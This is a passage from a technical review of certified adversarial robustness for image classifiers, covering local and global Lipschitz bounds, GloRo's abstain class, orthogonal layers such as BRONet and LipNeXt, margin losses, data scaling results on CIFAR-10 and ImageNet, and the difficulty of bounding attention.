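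ECLipsE-Gen-Local splits the condition into one small problem per layer and passes a matrix with the accumulated information from each layer to the next, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of layers. At each layer, the method also works out which inputs the units can receive within the ball and uses this to narrow the limits on their slopes. Both limits become 0 for a ReLU unit that stays off throughout the ball and 1 for a unit that stays on. A faster variant replaces each small problem with a formula. As the ball shrinks, the bounds approach the norm of the gradient matrix at its centre, the smallest value a valid bound can have.

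Huang and colleagues had to give up this improved treatment of units that stay on. The calculation covers neighbouring layers together, so it can use cancellation between the weights on either side of a linear unit. Xu and Sivaranjani don't use the bound in training, which would require solving these problems again for every image after every change to the weights.

The same framework also gives a global bound if the slope limits stay at 0 and 1 for every unit. Computing both bounds for one network would show how much of the improvement comes from restricting the region, since the rest of the calculation is the same. Comparing BCP with Huang and colleagues' method shows this less clearly, because the two methods also produce different networks.

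## How globally constrained networks regained accuracy

On CIFAR-10, the MaxMin network trained with GloRo's global bound certified 58.4 per cent of test images at a radius of 36/255. By 2026, a globally constrained network had certified 81.7 per cent at the same radius, with 92.7 per cent clean accuracy. Roughly six to eight points of the rise in certified accuracy came from generated training images, and the rest from better layers, changed losses and much larger networks.

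### A class for inputs that cannot be certified

GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, adds one output to the network, written $\bot$, which means "cannot certify". Let $j$ be the class with the highest score $y_j$, and let $K_i$ be an upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant of the score for class $i$. The extra output has the score

$$y_\bot=\max_{i\neq j}\big(y_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\epsilon\big).$$

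Within a distance of $\epsilon$, a rival's score can rise by at most $K_i\epsilon$ and the leading score can fall by at most $K_j\epsilon$. If $y_j$ is above $y_\bot$, no rival can overtake it and the prediction is certified. The two worst cases may not occur in the same direction, so a tighter version bounds the slope of the difference $y_j-y_i$ directly.

The network abstains wherever $\bot$ has the highest score, including on every input within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. Abstaining in that strip does not reduce accuracy if the strip contains no data.

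Training treats $\bot$ as an ordinary class that is never the right answer and minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss. To lower the loss on an image, the correct class has to beat $\bot$ as well as its rivals. Since the Lipschitz bounds are part of the score of $\bot$, the gradient of the loss reaches them too. If the scores stay fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to $K_i+K_j$, for the strongest rival $i$, is

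$$\epsilon\,p_\bot,$$

where $p_\bot$ is the probability that the network assigns to $\bot$. The pressure to become less steep is therefore strongest for images that the network can't yet certify, and it fades once the correct class has a comfortable lead over $\bot$.

The GloRo loss penalizes needless steepness, as the two one-dimensional classifiers show. The classes have scores $f(x)/2$ and $-f(x)/2$, the data points are at $-1$ and $+1$, and $\epsilon=0.5$. For $f(x)=\tanh(100x)$, the Lipschitz bounds of the two scores add up to 100, so $\bot$ scores 49 higher than the correct class and the loss is about 49. For $f(x)=x$, the correct class scores 0.5 higher than $\bot$ and the loss is 0.68. The GloRo loss is therefore much lower for the line, although the adversarial training loss was slightly lower for the steep curve.

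GloRo doesn't fix the Lipschitz constant at any value. Multiplying the line's scores by ten lowers its loss to 0.007, because the lead over $\bot$ grows with the scores. The same change raises the steep curve's loss to about 490.

Leino and colleagues expected this loss to make the slope more uniform, so that the global constant would be close to the local ones. Their existence theorem allows for this, and the BCP network's nearly equal local and global bounds fit the expectation.

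Leino and colleagues got better results with a variant modelled on TRADES. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, based on the divergence between the network's probabilities with and without the extra class. TRADES searches for an attack, so it underestimates how often predictions can change, while the GloRo variant overestimates it.

### The practical case for a global bound

A global bound is the same for every input, so one calculation serves a whole batch of images. A local bound differs from image to image, so the memory required grows with the size of the batch. Fewer images then fit on the processor at once, which slows training further.

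Leino and colleagues trained a large network on Tiny ImageNet in hours. On MNIST they certified 63 per cent of test images at a radius of 1.58, several points more than any earlier method.

The certificates are guaranteed to hold only if the computed bound is no smaller than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certifier for such networks and found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, yet more images had adversarial examples within that radius than would be possible if the certificates were correct. A general weakness is that stopping power iteration too early underestimates the norms and so makes the certified radius too large. Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies matrices instead of a single vector, approaches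 the norm from above and avoids this error.

### Layers that preserve length

Orthogonal layers preserve the length of every vector, so they avoid both the slack of ill-conditioned layers and the shortening of gradients. Keeping a matrix orthogonal is difficult because training changes it. Brau and colleagues group the solutions by where they impose the constraint: in the loss, in the formula for the weights or in the optimizer.

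Parseval networks, an early method, penalize $\|W^\top W-I\|^2$, which is zero only when $W$ is orthogonal. With the right step size, a gradient step on this penalty is the same as one step of a classical algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. But there is only time for a few such steps after each training update, so the layers end up nearly orthogonal and their norms may exceed 1.

Most later methods let training change an unrestricted matrix and compute an orthogonal one from it. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the formula

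$$W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

The matrix $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of $V$. Subtracting twice the projection from the vector reverses that part and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector's length stays the same. For example, if $V$ is the single column $(1,-1)$, then $W$ swaps the two coordinates.

$V$ can have far fewer columns than rows, which saves time and memory. But $W$ is always symmetric, so one such layer can't represent a quarter turn, though two in a row can. For convolutions, Lai and colleagues apply the formula after a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate small matrix at each frequency. Two earlier kinds of orthogonal convolution, SOC and LOT, relied on truncated series or repeated approximation, and errors in these steps could push a layer's norm above 1.

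The type of layer seems to matter little for accuracy. Lai and colleagues put seven types into the same basic architecture and trained them with the same loss and generated images. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy ranged from 76.4 to 78.3 per cent. LOT scored lowest, but it uses so much memory that the network had room for only two backbone layers instead of twelve. Ordinary convolutions with a penalty on their Lipschitz bound reached 78.1 per cent, 0.2 points below the new orthogonal layer.

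Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, moved the constraint into the optimizer. Their network starts with orthogonal matrices, and each training step multiplies a matrix by another orthogonal one:

$$W\leftarrow W\exp(A),\qquad A^\top=-A.$$

The exponential of such an $A$ is always orthogonal, but computing it exactly at every step would be slow. Large networks train with small steps, so $A$ is small and the first few terms of the power series are usually enough. The small errors add up, so once per pass through the data the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

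No one has found a similar update for convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues therefore dropped convolutions and mixed information between neighbouring positions by shifting some channels one pixel up, down, left or right. They justify this with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to $1$ or $-1$. The theorem holds for kernels up to about half the width of the image, but not for all larger ones. For example, on a row of three pixels, the kernel $(2/3,\,2/3,\,-1/3)$ also preserves length.

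In ablations on CIFAR-10, removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy from 73.2 to 53.6 per cent, as expected, since the network can't compare neighbouring pixels without them. The refinements mattered much less. Leaving out the periodic correction lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and replacing the network's activation with MaxMin lowered it by 0.5. That activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. If it took the absolute value of half the channels instead, it would be equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation.

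### Losses that share out the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can certify only tiny radii unless training encourages large margins. One common loss subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. For a network with Lipschitz constant 1, an offset of $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$ makes this equivalent to using the worst-case scores from training with local bounds. Kai Hu, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced LiResNet, a residual network, in 2023 to certify predictions on ImageNet. Its loss, EMMA, adjusts the offsets for each image so that it requires the full radius only against classes that are close competitors.

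Lai and colleagues wanted a loss that stops rewarding an image once its margin is large. Their logit annealing loss is

$$-T\,(1-p)^\beta\log p,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class after the offset and $T$ is a temperature. The factor $(1-p)^\beta$ shrinks quickly as $p$ approaches 1, so images with comfortable margins have little influence and training concentrates on the others.

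They motivate it with a capacity argument. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions measures how well the class can fit random signs. For functions with Lipschitz constant $L$, they bound it by

$$\frac{L}{\tau n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|,$$

where $\tau$ is the required margin. They also prove that the training loss can't fall far below the classifier's error rate if the complexity is low. From this they conclude that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every image a large margin.

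This conclusion doesn't follow for CIFAR-10. If pixel values typically differ from their mean by 0.25, an image has a norm of about 14. At a radius of 36/255 and $L=1$, the required margin is 0.2, so the bound on the complexity is about 70. But the loss lies between 0 and 1, so its complexity can never exceed 1, and the bound places no restriction on the network here. The bound also has the same value for any number of images with the same average norm.

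The loss still helps, mainly on harder data. On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, it raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 35.3 to 36.6 per cent. Length-preserving pooling brought this to 37.1 per cent, and the new orthogonal layers brought it to 37.6. On CIFAR-10, the loss raised the certified accuracy of Lai and colleagues' larger network, BRONet-L, from 70.2 to 70.6 per cent, but lowered it slightly at three times the radius.

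### Separating size from data

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, as reported by Lai and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues. Many of the older figures come from the original papers, so the training recipes differ. The generated images are new pictures made by diffusion models in the style of the training set.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
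|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large (2021) | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| LOT-20 (2022) | 18 million | No | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| AOL Large (2022) | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% |
| SLL X-Large (2023) | 236 million | No | 73.3% | 64.8% |
| LiResNet (2024 version) | 83 million | No | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| BRONet-L (2025) | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% |
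| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| LiResNet (2024 version) | 83 million | Yes | 87.0% | 78.1% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |

Parameter count explains little of the difference in accuracy between designs. SLL X-Large has more than three times as many parameters as BRONet-L, but its certified accuracy is six points lower. Within one design, more parameters help. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy by 2.0.

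Generated images helped more, adding 8.3 points of certified accuracy to LiResNet, 7.7 to BRONet and 6.0 to the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. Clean accuracy also rose by 3 to 6 points. The constraint was the same with and without the extra images, so the earlier shortfall can't have come from the constraint alone.

The effect of network size also depended on the training data. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues report that even larger networks gained clean accuracy but lost certified accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy by 2.5 points at 36/255 and 0.9 points at 108/255. They did not report results for the 64-million-parameter network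 with generated images, so the effects of size and data can't be fully compared.

The ranking depends on the radius. At 108/255, AOL Large still certifies 49.0 per cent without generated images, more than either LipNeXt model, but its clean accuracy is 10 to 13 points lower.

On ImageNet, with its much larger training set, size matters more clearly.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
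|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Hu and colleagues describe their largest LipNeXt network as 3 per cent better than earlier work at this radius, which is true if networks that use generated images are excluded. BRONet with generated images comes within half a point of LipNeXt's certified accuracy with about one twenty-third of the parameters, though LipNeXt's clean accuracy is still nearly five points higher.

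Hu and colleagues tested the effect of size more cleanly by training networks of several widths on 400 ImageNet classes at the much larger radius of 1. With 32 layers, certified accuracy rose from 22.9 per cent at about 64 million parameters to 30.0 per cent at 1 billion, gaining between 1.6 and 2.0 points with each doubling and showing no sign of levelling off. Adding depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

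Networks this large are feasible because global constraints take little computation. On one machine with eight processors, the billion-parameter LipNeXt needed 8.9 minutes for a pass through ImageNet, while BRONet, less than a tenth of its size, needed 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt is fast partly because it trains with low-precision numbers. Brau and colleagues caution that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

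### Fitting the training set and learning from it

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that the main limit on certified accuracy is the amount of training data, not capacity. To test whether capacity was the limit, they tried to make 1-Lipschitz networks overfit CIFAR-10. They set a large target margin, turned off the random cropping and flipping that usually make memorization harder, and trained for 3,000 passes through the data.

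A plain fully connected network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 over the whole space reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1, seven times the usual one. This constraint therefore left enough capacity to fit the training images robustly, which contradicts the idea that such networks can't make their training loss small. The network's accuracy on test images was much worse at every radius.

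Prach and Lampert then trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over smaller subsets to keep the total computation the same. Certified accuracy on test images rose by about five points each time the number of training images doubled. Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 followed a similar pattern, with slower gains when data were very scarce and when accuracy approached 100 per cent. More computation with the same data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. With long enough training, the fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one, although convolutions are a great advantage in ordinary image classification.

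Generated images raise certified accuracy less than this trend would suggest. Lai and colleagues added 4 million of them to CIFAR-10's 50,000 real images, which amounts to more than six doublings. At five points per doubling, certified accuracy would have risen by over 30 points and reached its ceiling, but LiResNet gained 8.3. Prach and Lampert also found that generated images helped less when they didn't enlarge the network. They suggest that lower image quality may be part of the reason. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2024) introduced one of the best generated sets, but it used a model trained on 940 million other pictures to help select the images, so not all of the gain comes from CIFAR-10's own images.

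Prach and Lampert prove that robust classification can need much more data. Their construction is close to the grid of Li and colleagues, in which a tiny feature reveals the label and the large features have to be memorized. They then looked for tiny but useful features in CIFAR-10. They used principal component analysis to rank 3,072 directions by how much the images vary along them, kept only some of these directions, and trained an ordinary and a 1-Lipschitz network on what was left.

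| Directions kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz, certified on training images | 1-Lipschitz, certified on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The last 2,560 directions contain only 2 per cent of the variance, yet an ordinary network classifies 85 per cent of test images correctly from them. A 1-Lipschitz network can certify almost none of its predictions from these directions, even on training images, because the differences between classes are too small. The first 16 directions contain enough variation for a robust network to fit many training images, but they are of little use for classifying new ones.

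A network constrained only near the data would also have to ignore these small features, because an attacker who can move an image by $\epsilon$ can erase any feature smaller than that. This helps explain why adversarial training also shows a large gap in accuracy between training and test images. It needs just as much data, too. According to Brau and colleagues, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 74 per cent, took 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

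Prach and Lampert also tested whether the unusual components of 1-Lipschitz networks prevent them from generalizing. They kept the architecture fixed and changed only the loss. The network reached 93.2 per cent clean accuracy and no certified accuracy with one loss setting, and 76.8 per cent clean and 61.7 per cent certified accuracy with another. The layers can therefore learn features that carry over to new images. But the first setting rescales the scores by their own spread, which leaves the classifier without a useful global bound, so the experiment doesn't show that high clean accuracy is compatible with large certificates.

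The 512-million-parameter LipNeXt is stronger evidence of that. Its clean accuracy is 92.7 per cent, close to the 94 per cent of Prach and Lampert's ordinary network, and its certified accuracy is 81.7 per cent. The comparison favours LipNeXt, which is far larger and was also trained on generated images.

The evidence on network size is compatible with the evidence on data. Prach and Lampert claim only that current networks have enough capacity for current training images, and they expect larger networks to help once there are many more images. LipNeXt's results with generated images fit this prediction. Even without extra images, increasing the parameter count from 64 to 256 million improved certified accuracy at the usual radius, so a larger network may learn better even when a smaller one can already fit the training set. Neither result suggests that the network was using its parameters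 to stay smooth in regions without data.

Data alone may not close the gap soon. Prach and Lampert use distances between images to estimate that CIFAR-10 varies in about 28 independent ways. The training set would need some $10^{31}$ images for a test image to have a training image within a distance of about 1, which would let even the nearest-neighbour rule classify robustly. A network that learns more than nearest neighbours should need far fewer images, but no one knows how many.

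### Attention

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have benefited more than any other from increases in size. They are hard to constrain globally because their central component, attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Attention takes a sequence of vectors called tokens and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them. If the rows of $x$ are the tokens and $d$ is their dimension, the output is

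$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{xW_QW_K^\top x^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)xW_V.$$

The input appears both in the weights of the average and in the values being averaged. If the tokens are far apart, a tiny change in the weights moves the average a long way.

Three tokens with one coordinate each are enough to see this. Place them at $t$, $a$ and $-a$, and set all the weight matrices to 1. At $t=0$, the first token's output is the plain average, which is 0. Its slope with respect to $t$ is

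$$\frac{1+2a^2}{3},$$

which is 1 for $a=1$ and 67 for $a=10$, and grows without limit as $a$ does.

Attention can have a local Lipschitz bound even where it has no global one, because its slope is finite on any bounded set of tokens. The objection to global constraints is therefore correct for attention on unbounded inputs. It is weaker for images, because pixel values have a fixed range. If the earlier layers have known Lipschitz bounds, the tokens that reach the attention layer are also bounded, so a finite constant exists over all possible images. That constant may be very large, since the slope can grow with the square of the size of the tokens.

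Brau and colleagues describe several ways to give attention a global bound. One replaces the product of two tokens in the softmax with the negative squared distance between them, though the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Another rescales the attention scores during training. LipsFormer (2023) replaces every component that lacks a bound. It compares tokens by the angle between them and replaces layer normalization, which divides a token by its own spread and so greatly amplifies changes when the spread is close to zero.

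These changes have mostly made training more stable. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt keeps the transformer's general layout, in which one step mixes information between positions and another processes the channels, but replaces attention with fixed shifts.
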